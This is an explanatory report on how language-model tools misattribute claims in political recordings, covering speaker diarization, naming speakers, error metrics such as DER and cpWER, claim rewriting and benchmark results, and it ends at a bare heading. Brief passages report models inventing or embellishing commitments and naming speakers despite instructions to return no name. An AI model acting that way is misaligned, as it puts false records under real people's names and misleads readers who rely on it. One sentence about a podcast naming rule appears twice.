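# Misattribution when language models extract claims from political conversations

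## How a conversation becomes a record of who claimed what

Politicians make many of their claims aloud, in debates, hearings, interviews and council meetings. Reporters used to have to listen to the recordings to find and check those claims. Software built on language models now does much of this work by turning the recording into text, working out which voice belongs to whom, picking out statements and filing them under people's names. An *accountability tool* is software of this kind that records public figures' statements so that others can check, compare or score them.

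Such tools are already in ordinary use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, supplies more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries with tools that process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Gigafact, an American non-profit, offers newsrooms a searchable database of more than 2,500 hours of political speech. In Hawaii, a think tank's tool called Open Hearings follows 26 government bodies, from county councils to neighborhood boards (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2025). The Greek platform OpenCouncil transcribes council meetings, identifies the speakers and writes summaries in ten municipalities (Innovation in Politics, *OpenCouncil*).

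The basic unit in these systems is the *attributed claim*, a record that a named person asserted a stated proposition on a stated occasion. Whether the record is true does not depend on whether the proposition is true. If a mayor says that crime fell by half when it rose, a record that the mayor said so is still correct. A *misattribution* is an attributed claim that is false of the person named because it has the wrong speaker, wording, strength or kind of speech act.

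### Two designs

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposes "reliability tracking" in *Design Sketches* (2025). This browser widget would rate public figures on their past statements. The system would compile a database of what a person has said in public, sample specific claims, timestamp them and classify each as a factual claim, a prediction or a promise. A language model would score factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened later, and promises by whether the person kept them in good time. The system would then combine the scores into a rating for each type of claim, and readers could see how each rating was reached. It might also report patterns, such as that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another.

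Forethought judged this "more-or-less feasible" in December 2025 and noted that early prototypes existed. A track record might use a few hundred to tens of thousands of claims and cost between cents and hundreds of dollars per person. Forethought expected some inaccuracy but thought it could be made small enough to leave a useful signal, which depends on whether errors average out in a score. It also listed the risk of being sued as an open problem. For vague claims, its best guess was to average over the plausible interpretations. But the design has no step for confirming that the person made the statement, so any errors in the database of statements carry through to the rest of the system.

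LiveFC (Venktesh and Setty, 2024), an earlier system, did build that database from raw sound. It transcribes a live broadcast, labels the speakers, extracts claims and displays a verdict on each within seconds. The Danish fact-checkers Tjekdet piloted it during the European Parliament election of June 2024. Venktesh and Setty also ran it on that year's first US presidential debate, where it attributed 352 claims to Donald Trump and 339 to Joe Biden. It found all 30 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined, and its verdicts mostly agreed with PolitiFact's.

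LiveFC's technology is now dated. Its language model was Mistral-7b, a small open model, and in its tests a small classifier trained for the task beat GPT-4 at judging whether evidence supported a claim. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes a newer system that combines large language models with web search and outperformed comparable earlier systems on benchmark datasets. However, better verdicts don't improve attribution, because a system can correctly refute a claim that the named person never made.

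Factiverse, the company behind LiveFC, now offers a product called Gather. According to Business Norway, a trade-promotion site, Gather extracts, stores and evaluates "every checkable claim" from political video and audio in more than 110 languages. Each report includes a transcript with speaker names and timestamps. More than 25 European newsrooms use the company's technology. In an interview for the National Press Club's *Norwegian Startup Helps Media Outlets Identify Disinformation* (2026), the company's chief executive said the system had identified a thousand checkable public statements related to the 2025 Czech election.

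### Four ways to be wrong about a speaker

In an invented exchange at a council meeting, Adams says, "If the audit is right, we may have overpaid, possibly by two million." Baker says, "Oh, brilliant. Let's just stop treating the water." Chen says, "People keep telling me the mayor took a bribe. I've seen no evidence of that." Adams says "Exactly" over Chen's last words.

A tool that processes these few seconds of talk could produce several false records, even from a transcript with every word right.

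| False record | What happened | Kind of misattribution |
|---|---|---|
| Adams said the city overpaid by two million. | Adams raised a possibility that depends on the audit. | Wrong strength |
| Baker wants to stop treating the water. | Baker was being sarcastic. | Wrong kind of speech act |
| Chen accused the mayor of bribery. | Chen passed on other people's accusation and said there was no evidence for it that Chen had seen. | Wrong kind of speech act |
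| Baker said "Exactly". | Adams said it. | Wrong speaker |

A record has the *wrong speaker* when it attributes words to someone who didn't say them. It has the *wrong words* when it changes what the person said, through mishearing or a bad paraphrase. None of the four records in the table has the wrong words, but leaving out the single word "no" would turn Chen's statement into a claim to have seen evidence of a bribe.

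A *wrong strength* error misstates a speaker's *commitment*, which is how firmly they present a proposition as true, from asserting it to merely mentioning it. A *hedge* is a word or construction that lowers commitment. Adams uses three in one sentence: the condition about the audit, "may" and "possibly". The false record includes the two million but omits all three hedges. A tool can also make the opposite error by recording a flat assertion as a guess.

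A speech act is what a person does by speaking, such as asserting, asking, joking or promising. A record has the *wrong kind of speech act* when it lists another kind of speech act as an assertion. Baker's remark is worded as a proposal but works as a complaint. Chen's first sentence is *reported speech*, words or views that a speaker presents as someone else's. To treat it as Chen's own accusation, a tool would need some sign of *endorsement*, the speaker's acceptance of the proposition, and Chen's next sentence suggests that Chen doesn't accept it.

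### From sound to names

Tools turn a recording into a set of attributed claims in stages: they transcribe the audio, label the voices, match the labels to names, select statements, rewrite them as claims and publish the record. The order varies between tools, and some stages may be merged, but each stage uses the output of earlier ones and usually cannot detect errors in it.

Misattribution can start with the audio. A politician's radio interview or podcast also contains advertisements and clips of other people talking. A tool that treats everything in the file as the guest's own speech will credit the guest with the advertiser's claims. According to Gigafact's update notes, one release of its tool, Parser, added a step that relabels advertisements, outside clips and misidentified speech to make the extracted claims more accurate.

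Speech recognition then turns the sound into words. LiveFC used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and passed audio to it only when a detector registered speech, so anything the detector missed never reached the transcript. According to one customer testimonial on Business Norway's page, Factiverse's debate transcripts are almost 95% accurate. That is good enough to follow an argument, but at that rate about two of the 37 words in the invented exchange would be wrong. A count of word errors gives every error the same weight, even though losing "may" or "no" produces a false record and losing "oh" barely affects the meaning.

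The transcript alone doesn't show who is speaking. *Diarization* divides the recording into stretches of speech and groups those that come from the same voice. LiveFC did this live. Every half second, a neural network processed the last five seconds of audio and estimated how likely each speaker was to be talking. The system ignored any voice whose probability fell below 0.65. For each remaining voice, it computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds, and compared it with the stored profiles of all the voices detected so far. It chose the assignment *m* that minimized the total distance Σ d(m(i), eᵢ), where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th voice in the window and m(i) is the stored profile matched to it. No two voices in the same window could share a profile. If a voice's distance from every profile exceeded 0.75, the system treated it as a new speaker.

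Adams's "Exactly" is hard for this procedure to attribute. Chen is still talking, so the window holds two voices, and because they cannot share a profile, the second cannot be Chen. The system has to choose between Adams, Baker and a new speaker based on one short word spoken while Chen is talking. If the second voice falls below the 0.65 threshold, the system drops it, but the transcriber may still catch the word. Since LiveFC matched words to speakers by timestamp, "Exactly" would then be assigned to Chen. Later stages may be unable to correct the error, because a timeline that shows only one speaker during overlapping speech lacks the timing information needed to separate the voices afterwards (*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, 2026).

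Researchers commonly measure this stage in two ways. The *diarization error rate*, or DER, is the total duration of missed speech, sound wrongly marked as speech, and speech assigned to the wrong speaker, divided by total speech time. *cpWER* is a word error rate computed speaker by speaker, so a correct word under the wrong speaker counts as an error. If a system transcribes all 37 words of the exchange correctly but gives "Exactly" to Baker, the ordinary word error rate is zero. The cpWER is about 5%, because one word is missing from Adams and Baker has one extra, which makes two errors in 37 words. Both measures describe a whole recording, so a low figure doesn't rule out a false record about a particular person. Venktesh and Setty called the link between claim and speaker essential but published neither figure for LiveFC. They measured how well it detected and judged claims.

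Diarization labels a voice only as, say, "speaker 2", so another step has to supply the name. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) processed more than 25,000 council meetings from 115 Californian cities with Whisper and pyannote, the diarization toolkit that LiveFC also drew on. They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, infer every speaker's name and role from what people said in each transcript. For 1,300 speakers also labelled by hand, the model agreed with the human labels 87% of the time on whether someone was a member of the government or of the public. Where both the model and the human labellers had found a name, the surnames matched exactly in 74% of cases. Most of the disagreements were real names attached to the wrong person's speech, and invented names were a smaller problem.

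That method works because members of the public almost always have to introduce themselves before they speak. Officials, the people an accountability tool exists to track, may not give their names. City Bureau is a journalism non-profit whose network pays residents to document public meetings. Its *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) quotes one of these residents, from Chicago, who found that board and council members "often don't say their names or have a name card". A meeting can also have many speakers to tell apart. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers and 830 speaking turns for one ten-hour hearing in October 2026. Gigafact once announced that its speaker identification had become 60% more accurate, but did not give the earlier accuracy. The same release let users override the model's choice of speaker.

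Omitting a speaker's name leaves a gap in the record, while assigning the wrong name, according to *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, "can attach a fact, decision, or action item to the wrong person".

### From statements to a published record

Readers don't want every sentence of a ten-hour hearing, so the tool selects some of them. LiveFC selected "check-worthy" sentences, meaning factual statements worth verifying. Its classifier did this well, with an F1 score of 0.90 on a test set of 100 sentences. F1 combines how many of the check-worthy sentences it found with how many of its selections were right. But judging sentences one at a time can misrepresent a speaker. "People keep telling me the mayor took a bribe" contains a serious factual allegation, while "I've seen no evidence of that" looks like a remark about Chen. If the selector keeps the first sentence and drops the second,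 the record comes close to presenting Chen as the accuser.

Spoken sentences also make poor database entries because they depend on what came before. *Decontextualization* means rewriting a statement so that it can be understood without the surrounding conversation. "We may have overpaid" needs to become something like "the city may have overpaid", and probably needs to say for what. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets two conditions for success: a reader can understand the claim in isolation, and the claim means the same in isolation as it did in context. A rewrite can easily meet the first condition but fail the second. "The city overpaid by two million" is clear on its own, but it omits the speaker's uncertainty.

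LiveFC's rewriting prompt favoured the first condition. It instructed the model to make the text more formal and self-contained, resolve pronouns and dates, and "remove redundant text". It also instructed the model to keep original quotes where possible, but included no instruction to preserve hedges, conditions or tone. A model could easily remove Baker's "Oh, brilliant" as redundant, but it is the only verbal sign that the next sentence is sarcastic. LiveFC rewrote sentences before deciding which were check-worthy, so its classifier never received the original wording.

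Some newer prompts compress claims even further. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) has a language model reduce samples of 30 tweets to their main claims, each a single-clause declarative statement with no explanation of how or why it holds. This is sensible for surveying what people argue about online, but it would be dangerous to apply to a named council member, because "if the audit is right" is a separate clause and would be cut. "Exactly" contains no proposition, so a rewriter has to supply one, and Adams ends up agreeing either that there is no evidence against the mayor or that the mayor took a bribe.

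The tool then publishes a name, a claim and often a verdict. The usual safeguard is a link to the *source span*, the exact stretch of transcript or recording on which the claim rests. Parser has a button beside each claim that opens the transcript at the right place. BetaNYC tells readers to quote from its transcripts only after checking the video. Hearst, the newspaper group, trains reporters to follow the timestamps in its meeting tool, Assembly, back to the source before they publish anything, according to INMA's *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*. These safeguards depend on someone following the link, and on the link leading to the recording. A summary or claim is *faithful* if the source supports everything in it. If the source is a transcript that wrongly attributes "Exactly" to Baker, the claim "Baker said 'Exactly'" is false even though it is faithful to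 the transcript.

Venktesh and Setty acknowledged that LiveFC's verdicts could be mistaken, so they had it display the evidence behind each one to let users judge for themselves. That evidence bears on whether a claim is true, but it may not reveal that the other candidate made the claim. Attributing a claim to the wrong speaker also changed both candidates' running totals on the screen. Business Norway describes Gather's store of processed material as a permanent archive for analysis over months or years, so a false entry remains available for every later comparison unless someone corrects it.

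A tool could instead withhold any claim whose speaker or meaning it cannot determine, which is called *abstention*. Forethought's sketch does not include abstention. When a statement has several plausible readings, the proposed system averages over them and scores the person anyway.

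## Matching voices to speakers in a recording

Software that separates voices labels every stretch of speech it detects, often without marking which labels are uncertain. A wrong label then looks the same as a right one in the transcript, and a tool that extracts claims from that transcript cannot withhold the ones whose speaker is uncertain.

### How software separates voices

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional diarization software as a chain of modules. A detector marks where the recording contains speech, and a segmentation model cuts the speech wherever the speaker seems to change. A neural network then converts each piece into an embedding. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups pieces with similar embeddings and labels the groups "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on.

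Clustering needs a threshold for how similar two pieces of audio must be to count as one voice. A strict threshold tends to split one person across two labels, and a loose one tends to merge two people under one label. Merging does more harm to a record of who said what because it puts one person's words under another's name, while a later step can still repair a split by giving both labels the same name.

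Overlapping speech is hard for this design because an embedding computed from two voices at once represents neither of them well. End-to-end systems use one network trained to estimate whether each of several speakers is talking at each moment, so they can detect two people talking at once. These networks work poorly on long recordings and large groups, so hybrid systems run them on short chunks and use clustering to match voices across chunks.

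An end-to-end network also has a fixed number of outputs, or slots. Streaming Sortformer, a live diarization system from Nvidia, has four. *Slots Are Not Speakers* (Menon, Nethil and Manohar, 2026) showed that when more than four people take part, the system reuses slots that have fallen silent. On an earnings call with 13 speakers, one slot was assigned to five different people over more than an hour. The system still detected the speech, but nothing in its output indicated that it had merged speakers.

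Some newer systems use a single speech language model that takes in audio and writes out words, speaker labels and timestamps together. In principle, it can use what people say as well as how they sound. For example, "Thank you, Councillor Baker" suggests that the speaker is about to change. However, the model has no separate diarization stage for a developer to inspect or replace.

Commercial transcription services can be just as hard to check from outside. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* reports tests on office meetings in which DiariZen, an open diarization model, detected 78.5% of the overlapping speech. Output from ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram showed no overlap because each word was labeled with exactly one speaker.

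### What the error rates count

The diarization error rate dates from a 2003 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. Because a system's labels are arbitrary, scoring starts by matching them to the real speakers in whatever way gives the lowest error. Then:

DER = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech time

The *Third DIHARD Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020) defines the total as the sum of each person's speaking time, so a second in which two people talk at once counts as two seconds.

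Suppose Adams's "Exactly" lasts 0.3 seconds in a meeting with an hour of speech. If a system gives the word to Baker and makes no other mistake, its DER is 0.3 / 3,600, or about 0.008%, which most published comparisons would round to zero. Yet the record now has Baker, not Adams, agreeing that there is no evidence against the mayor. A DER of 1%, which would be excellent, allows 36 seconds of error in the same hour, enough to misattribute 120 words of that length.

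Some evaluations would not count the mistake. Human annotators cannot mark the start and end of speech exactly, so scorers often ignore a margin around each boundary, called a collar. A collar of 0.25 seconds on each side of a boundary excludes a 0.3-second word entirely.

DER also gives most weight to whoever talks most. The *Jaccard error rate*, or JER, weights all speakers equally. For each person, it divides the time that the system and the human annotators both assign to that person by the time that either assigns, and subtracts the result from one. It then averages over speakers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) reports a DER of 4.6% and a JER of 28.0% for a Jersey City council meeting. The gap suggests that the system labeled the speech of the people who talked most accurately, but did badly on some of the brief speakers.

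cpWER counts words instead of seconds. It joins up everything each speaker said, matches labels to speakers so as to minimize errors, and computes:

cpWER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech has 9,000 words, so the two errors from a misplaced "Exactly" add about 0.02%, which is more than the word adds to DER but still too small to notice.

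A time-constrained version, tcpWER, uses the same formula but matches two words only if their timestamps are close, usually within five seconds. In *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, had a cpWER of 39.1% but a tcpWER of 126.3% when transcribing office meetings. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Many of the model's words were right and under the right speaker, but its timestamps were far off, so in an accountability tool, a reader who clicked through to check a claim would land in the wrong part of the recording.

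For the same reason, DER and cpWER can rank systems differently. *Indic DiarBench* (Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues, 2026) compared transcription systems on conversations in 22 Indian languages. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the worst DER, 74.0%, but its cpWER of 58.9% was better than the 63.2% of Deepgram's service, which had a DER of 32.0%. A vendor's figure for one measure is therefore a poor guide to the other.

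### How well current systems do

*MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven systems on 32.7 hours of recordings, mostly in Chinese and English. The recordings include meetings, podcasts, television, live streams and conversations in cars, with 2 to 14 speakers and an average overlap of 22%. The researchers chose them to vary widely in number of speakers, amount of overlap, similarity of voices, speed of turn-taking and sound quality. They also favoured recordings that combined several difficulties, so the overall scores reflect a harder mix than everyday audio.

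| System | Design | DER | cpWER | Units excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize-Pro | Single speech model | 10.96% | 21.95% | 15 |
| MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize | Single speech model | 12.74% | 24.94% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | General multimodal model | 17.97% | 29.43% | 5 |
| pyannote + Qwen3-ASR | Pipeline of modules | 17.35% | 43.25% | 0 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Single speech model | 20.19% | 43.41% | 10 |
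| SoulX-Transcriber | Single speech model | 19.42% | 49.16% | 8 |
| Doubao ASR 2.0 | Commercial service | 39.52% | 55.37% | 4 |

The leading system's scores leave out 15 units, each the audio sent in one request, because it refused three and gave impossible timestamps, such as an end before a start, for the other 12. The related system MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize had no exclusions, so its scores of 12.74% and 24.94% are a safer guide to what a user would get. The DER scores also use a half-second collar, which excludes a word as short as "Exactly".

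The cpWER counts transcription errors as well as misattributed words. The leading system's ordinary word error rate, which ignores speakers, was 22.49%, slightly above its cpWER, so most of its errors were probably in transcription. (The ordinary rate can be higher because overlapping speech has no single correct word order.) For the pyannote pipeline, taking speakers into account raised the error rate from 34.96% to 43.25%, which suggests that the pipeline assigned many correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker.

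Seven months earlier, pipelines had the advantage. Tawara and colleagues compared VibeVoice with DiCoW, a pipeline in which DiariZen separates the speakers and a version of Whisper then transcribes each one. In two-speaker interviews, VibeVoice had a cpWER of 16.0% and DiCoW 14.5%. The gap was wider in office meetings with three to seven people (35.8% and 23.2%) and at four-person dinner parties (68.8% and 34.0%). Another speech language model, Voxtral, detected more than 50 speakers at some of the dinner parties, so Tawara and colleagues could not score it on the dinner parties.

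In the October results, the best single models handle groups much better than VibeVoice, which only tied with the pyannote pipeline. General-purpose models may have improved too. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a cpWER of 58.3% on the easy two-speaker interviews in March, while Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash came third in MS-Bench. But the October results don't show that single models have overtaken pipelines in general, because MS-Bench includes only one pipeline, and not DiCoW.

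### Overlap, similar voices and large groups

To isolate the effect of overlap, He and colleagues compared utterances within the same recording. When other people talked through at least half of an utterance, the word error rate was 27 to 39 percentage points higher than in utterances with no overlap, depending on the system. The share of utterances attributed to the wrong speaker was 4 to 19 points higher.

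Systems usually detected speech during an overlap. Depending on the system, at least one speaker label covered 71 to 93% of the overlapped speech, but the correct speaker's label covered only 31 to 63%. Some systems mostly omit overlapped speech instead of mislabeling it. Tawara and colleagues found that VibeVoice often transcribed only the dominant speaker during an overlap and dropped short replies made entirely while someone else was talking. It would probably have omitted Adams's "Exactly", which is a safer error than attributing it to the wrong speaker.

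Even in speech without any overlap, all seven systems in MS-Bench were more likely to swap words between two people the more alike they sounded, though the correlations were modest (0.25 to 0.32). If two members of a council sound alike, a tool will tend to move claims between them in meeting after meeting. A reliability score like the one Forethought proposes can average out random errors over many claims, but not a persistent confusion between two people.

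Systems also misattributed more utterances within half a second of a change of speaker. The share rose by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points, while word errors did not change significantly. Short answers to questions, such as "No" or "I did", fall within that half second. Poor sound raised word errors in every system but made little difference to attribution.

Larger groups are harder too, though the effect of group size is difficult to separate from that of overlap. To isolate the effect of group size, He and colleagues compared recordings only with others from the same dataset and adjusted for overlap. All six systems they could analyse this way made more attribution errors when there were more speakers, and the link was statistically significant for four.

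Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested five diarization models on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages and found that a model's design mattered more than the number of speakers. The best model, the commercial service pyannoteAI, had a diarization error rate (DER) of 11.2% overall. Its DER was lower with five or more speakers (6.6%) than with two (9.9%), but most of the recordings with five or more were English television programmes and press events, in which people rarely talked over one another. With five or more speakers, the original Sortformer, which was built for up to four, had a DER of 23.9%, about double its rate with two.

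A system with too few slots can fail badly in a formal hearing. Menon and colleagues ran Streaming Sortformer on four hearings of India's Supreme Court, which had between 5 and 23 speakers. The system found four speakers in every hearing, and its cpWER was 82.7%. They then added a program that compares each stretch of speech with the voices heard so far and relabels it if it matches a different speaker. The cpWER fell to 24.4%, not far above the 15.9% that the same speech recognizer achieved with perfect diarization. In the hearing with 23 speakers, the combined system found 20 of them.

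The fix can mislabel people who say little, because the program creates a new identity only after 15 seconds of someone's speech or more than ten separate stretches of it. Until then, their words stay under the slot's label, which may belong to someone else. The fix also raised DER from 25.3% to 30.0% in the hearing with five speakers.

### The same person in the next meeting

A track record covers many occasions, but diarization labels start afresh with each recording. "Speaker 2" on Monday may be "speaker 5" on Thursday. cpWER cannot detect a failure to connect them, because it matches labels to people separately for each recording. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* measures persistent attribution with speaker-identified cpWER, or SI-cpWER, which allows only one matching for the whole collection. Let E_r(m) be the number of word errors in recording r when m matches labels to people,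 and let N be the total number of words. Then:

cpWER = Σ_r min_m E_r(m) / N

SI-cpWER = min_m Σ_r E_r(m) / N

Suppose Adams and Baker each say 100 words in each of two meetings. A system transcribes everything perfectly but swaps their labels in the second meeting. Its cpWER is zero. Any single matching of labels to speakers across both meetings gets one meeting wrong, so up to 200 of the 400 words count as errors and SI-cpWER can reach 50%.

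The study ran eight systems on 129 office meetings, on the same meetings with added noise, and on two long dinner parties. Each system processed the recordings in order and built up a store of voiceprints (samples of how each person sounds) to recognize people who returned. ThyVoice had the best average SI-cpWER, 47.1%, against 54.8% for the next system, which used ElevenLabs. ThyVoice belongs to Foyer, which employs the study's authors. ThyVoice's lead over the open system SE-DiCoW came entirely from the dinner parties. SE-DiCoW did better on the office meetings, which are closer to a council session, both without added noise (32.2% against 34.9%) and with it (49.5% against 51.3%).

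A system can do well on single recordings and still fail to recognize the same person across recordings. At the dinner parties, the ElevenLabs system had the lowest cpWER, 44.3%, but its SI-cpWER was 74.2%. In the clean office meetings, the pyannoteAI system created 75 identities for a total of 12 people, and the OpenAI system created 71. A system with this problem would split one politician's statements across about six profiles.

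Overlapping speech can cause lasting errors in speaker matching when a system uses it to build voiceprints. In a test on 20 meetings, one version of ThyVoice built its voiceprints only from speech without overlap, and another also used overlapping speech. Their cpWERs were almost equal, at 42.5% and 42.9%, but their SI-cpWERs were 41.4% and 67.8%. The individual transcripts were about equally good, but the version that included overlapping speech repeatedly matched them to the wrong people.

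### Putting a name to a voice

A tool can name frequent speakers by comparing each voice with labelled voiceprints. This suits a council or parliament, whose membership is public and changes slowly. If no stored voiceprint is similar enough, the tool can leave the speaker unnamed. Witnesses and members of the public usually have no voiceprint on file, so their names have to come from elsewhere, most often from the conversation itself.

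Nguyen, Dernoncourt and colleagues trained a model to name the speakers in transcripts of CNN and NPR interviews (*Identifying Speakers in Dialogue Transcripts*, 2024). For each name in the transcript, the model estimated whether it belonged to the person speaking, the previous speaker or the next one. The names it gave were right 80.3% of the time, but it named only half of the speakers. Even a perfect model could have named only 67% of them, because nobody mentioned the others by name.

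Language models now read whole transcripts, but they still confuse participants with one another. In Martin and Venugopal's study of Californian council meetings, Gemini 3 Flash and a human labeller both supplied names for 960 speakers. The two names were completely different for 125 of them, or 13%. In 86% of those cases, the model's name appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so the model had probably attributed one participant's words to another. The model also named 128 people whom the human labellers left unnamed, despite instructions to return no name when it wasn't confident. The labellers worked from the same transcripts, not from the recordings, so these figures measure agreement between the model and the labellers and may miss errors that both made.

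*Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024) describes a simple rule that assigns the host's name to the first voice that says it. This works when hosts introduce themselves, but it would mislabel as the host an announcer who says the name first, or a guest who opens with "Thanks for having me, Sam".

 That works when hosts introduce themselves, but it would misname an announcer, or a guest who opens with "Thanks for having me, Sam".

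### Councils, courts and television debates

Most of these benchmarks use meetings, interviews or dinner parties, and none of them covers a parliament. The closest evidence comes from seven complete meetings of local bodies in the United States, which Liu and colleagues annotated to test pyannote. DER ranged from 0.4% at a special meeting in Jersey City to 21.7% in Brockton, Massachusetts, and averaged 7.6% when weighted by speech time. Outside Brockton, it never exceeded 6.8%. Brockton's recordings came mostly from school-committee and subcommittee sessions, which had more noise and overlapping speech.

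The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the annotators corrected pyannote's output rather than starting from scratch. They also checked pairs of clips from four cities, where pyannote had given both clips in a pair the same label, and judged that 12.2% of the pairs came from two different people. Overlapping speech was the main cause. Liu and colleagues discarded every segment shorter than half a second, which is reasonable for measuring who holds the floor but would remove a short reply like "Exactly".

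Television debates can be much harder. In *Lightweight Target-Speaker-Based Overlap Transcription for Practical Streaming ASR*, Pražák, Kunešová and Psutka (2025) tested a live transcription system on ten hours of Czech debates, chosen because the guests often talked over one another. Overlapping speech made up 16% of the recording time. The system got 3.7% of words wrong when one person was speaking and 68.0% wrong during overlaps. An extended version that transcribed each overlapping speaker separately reduced the error rate during overlaps to 35.8%. About half of the overlaps lasted no more than a second, which Pražák and colleagues considered too short to identify a speaker reliably. If the same person was talking before and after such an overlap, their system treated the whole stretch as that person's speech.

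A microphone for each speaker helps most when the chamber publishes each one as a separate channel, because a tool can then largely tell who is speaking from which channel is active. If the chamber publishes only a mixed soundtrack, the tool has to separate the voices again. Mehendale and colleagues recorded online meetings with one microphone per participant, then gave the systems a single mixed track. The diarization error rate (DER) was 9.7% for Santali, where 6.5% of the speech overlapped, and 27.7% for Telugu, where 24.7% overlapped. The languages differ in other ways too, but clear sound from every participant did not prevent errors when people talked at once.

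*PUBLICSPEAK* (2025), a project that analyses council meetings, found recordings in which speakers had left their microphones off or the audience drowned them out. Its transcription software also often invented text when given segments of about a second. Transcribing segments of about 30 seconds instead reduced the problem.

Scores from meeting benchmarks therefore probably understate how accurately a tool can identify the speaker of a prepared speech in an orderly chamber. They are a better guide to a heated debate, and they may overstate accuracy for a heckle from a member whose microphone is off. All three can occur in the same sitting, so a tool needs a separate estimate, for each claim, of how likely it is to have identified the right speaker.

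## Keeping track of who said what in a correct transcript

Even when every line of a transcript carries the right name, a language model can credit a statement to the wrong person. *DecisionTraceBench* (Du, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the scripts of 26 Chinese conversations about finance, each with two to four labelled speakers. For every item under discussion, such as the size of a loan, the models had to give a history of who proposed a figure, who put it on hold, who took it up again and who settled it. The best model, OpenAI's Astra, got 133 of the 308 histories completely right. In another 38, about one in eight of the total, it named the wrong speaker for at least one step.

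The labels did help, since Astra made speaker errors in 72 histories when it didn't have them. But models sometimes failed to account for changes in the labels. Du and colleagues wrote ten of the conversations in two versions, changing who said or confirmed certain things. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 got both versions right for 34% of items where the correct history was the same in both, but for only 5% where it differed. Astra's figures were 44% and 35%. The items where the history differed may also have been harder in other ways.

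Speaker errors are rarer when a model only has to answer questions about a meeting. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models the full transcripts of 20 meetings and asked up to 200 questions about each meeting. Of the 1,049 faulty answers they found, 168 attributed a statement, proposal or objection to the wrong participant. The models' failure rates, combined with the share of failures of this kind, imply that GPT-5.2-chat named the wrong person in roughly 0.6% of its answers, GPT-4.1 in 1.4% and GPT-4.1-mini in 3%.

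Those rates are probably too high for everyday questions, because the software that wrote the questions produced more of the kinds that had caused trouble. Another language model graded the answers. Even so, a rate of 0.6% matters for a tool that publishes many claims. If that rate carried over to claim extraction, the tool would put about four claims under the wrong name in a debate with 700, which is roughly how many LiveFC found in one debate.

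Some of the other faulty answers would also create false records about named people. In nearly 16% of its failures, GPT-5.2-chat invented or embellished a task or commitment, for instance by making up who had agreed to do something. Eight of the meetings were parliamentary sessions, with up to 105 speakers. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 3.4% of answers about these sessions, compared with 7.0% for product-design meetings, but Khairy and colleagues classed 41% of the parliamentary failures as severe, compared with 22% for product design.

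### How a model loses the speaker

In another invented exchange at the council, Adams says, "We think the stadium loan was a mistake." Baker asks, "Was it illegal?" Chen says, "Yes, in my view." Adams says, "I wouldn't go that far."

Chen made the allegation, in four words that mean nothing without Baker's question. Only Baker used the word "illegal", so a model that looks for the person who said the key word will attribute the allegation to Baker, who was only asking. Adams declined to endorse the allegation and didn't repeat it, so a model that reads Adams's last remark on its own can't tell what Adams was declining to endorse.

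Pronouns cause similar trouble. Adams's "we" could mean a party, a committee or the whole council, and the exchange doesn't show which. In the largest group of failures Khairy and colleagues found, 27% of the total, a model had turned vague wording such as "this" into a confident claim. When a speaker says "this is unacceptable", the model has to choose what "this" refers to, and the record then presents that choice as the speaker's view.

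Summaries also replace "I" and "you" with names, which can introduce errors even with only two speakers. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people check 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, all written by Llama 3.3, an older open model. In 24% of the summaries, the model put turns in the wrong order or gave one participant's words to the other. In 21%, it presented a participant's claim as fact, which can later lead to a misattribution. For example, if a summary of the council exchange reads "Adams called the illegal loan a mistake", Chen's allegation that the loan was illegal has become part of Adams's statement.

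Barić, Padó and Papay (2024), in *Actor Identification in Discourse*, tested whether software could name the person or organization behind a political claim in German newspaper reports, where the text near the claim often says only "he". They compared Llama 2, an older language model, with a pipeline of smaller models trained for the task. Llama 2 was slightly better at finding the right actor (an F1 score of 63 against 60), but much worse at giving the name in the standard form that a database needs (43 against 53). For example, it might write "Merkel" for Angela Merkel, or add a job title. Giving the pipeline Llama 2's answer as a hint raised its scores to 70 and 59 respectively.

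The naming problem also affects databases filled by models newer than Llama 2, which is long out of date. Two forms of one name can split a politician's record, and a bare surname can merge the records of two politicians who share it. Some of Llama 2's outright mistakes named an institution instead of a person. It credited the European Commission with a claim by Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, and Germany with a claim by a man called Thomas Bauer.

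Models can also merge the views of people who hold similar positions. Adams and Chen both criticised the loan, so a summary might say that both considered it improper, which overstates Adams's criticism and understates Chen's. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes this problem in a meeting tool, where the model wrote generic summaries that blurred the differences between people discussing the same topic. The developers changed the prompt to ask for more specific wording and to discourage near-identical summaries. However, a model told to make speakers sound different may invent a disagreement between two people who agree.

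### One member's view under a party's name

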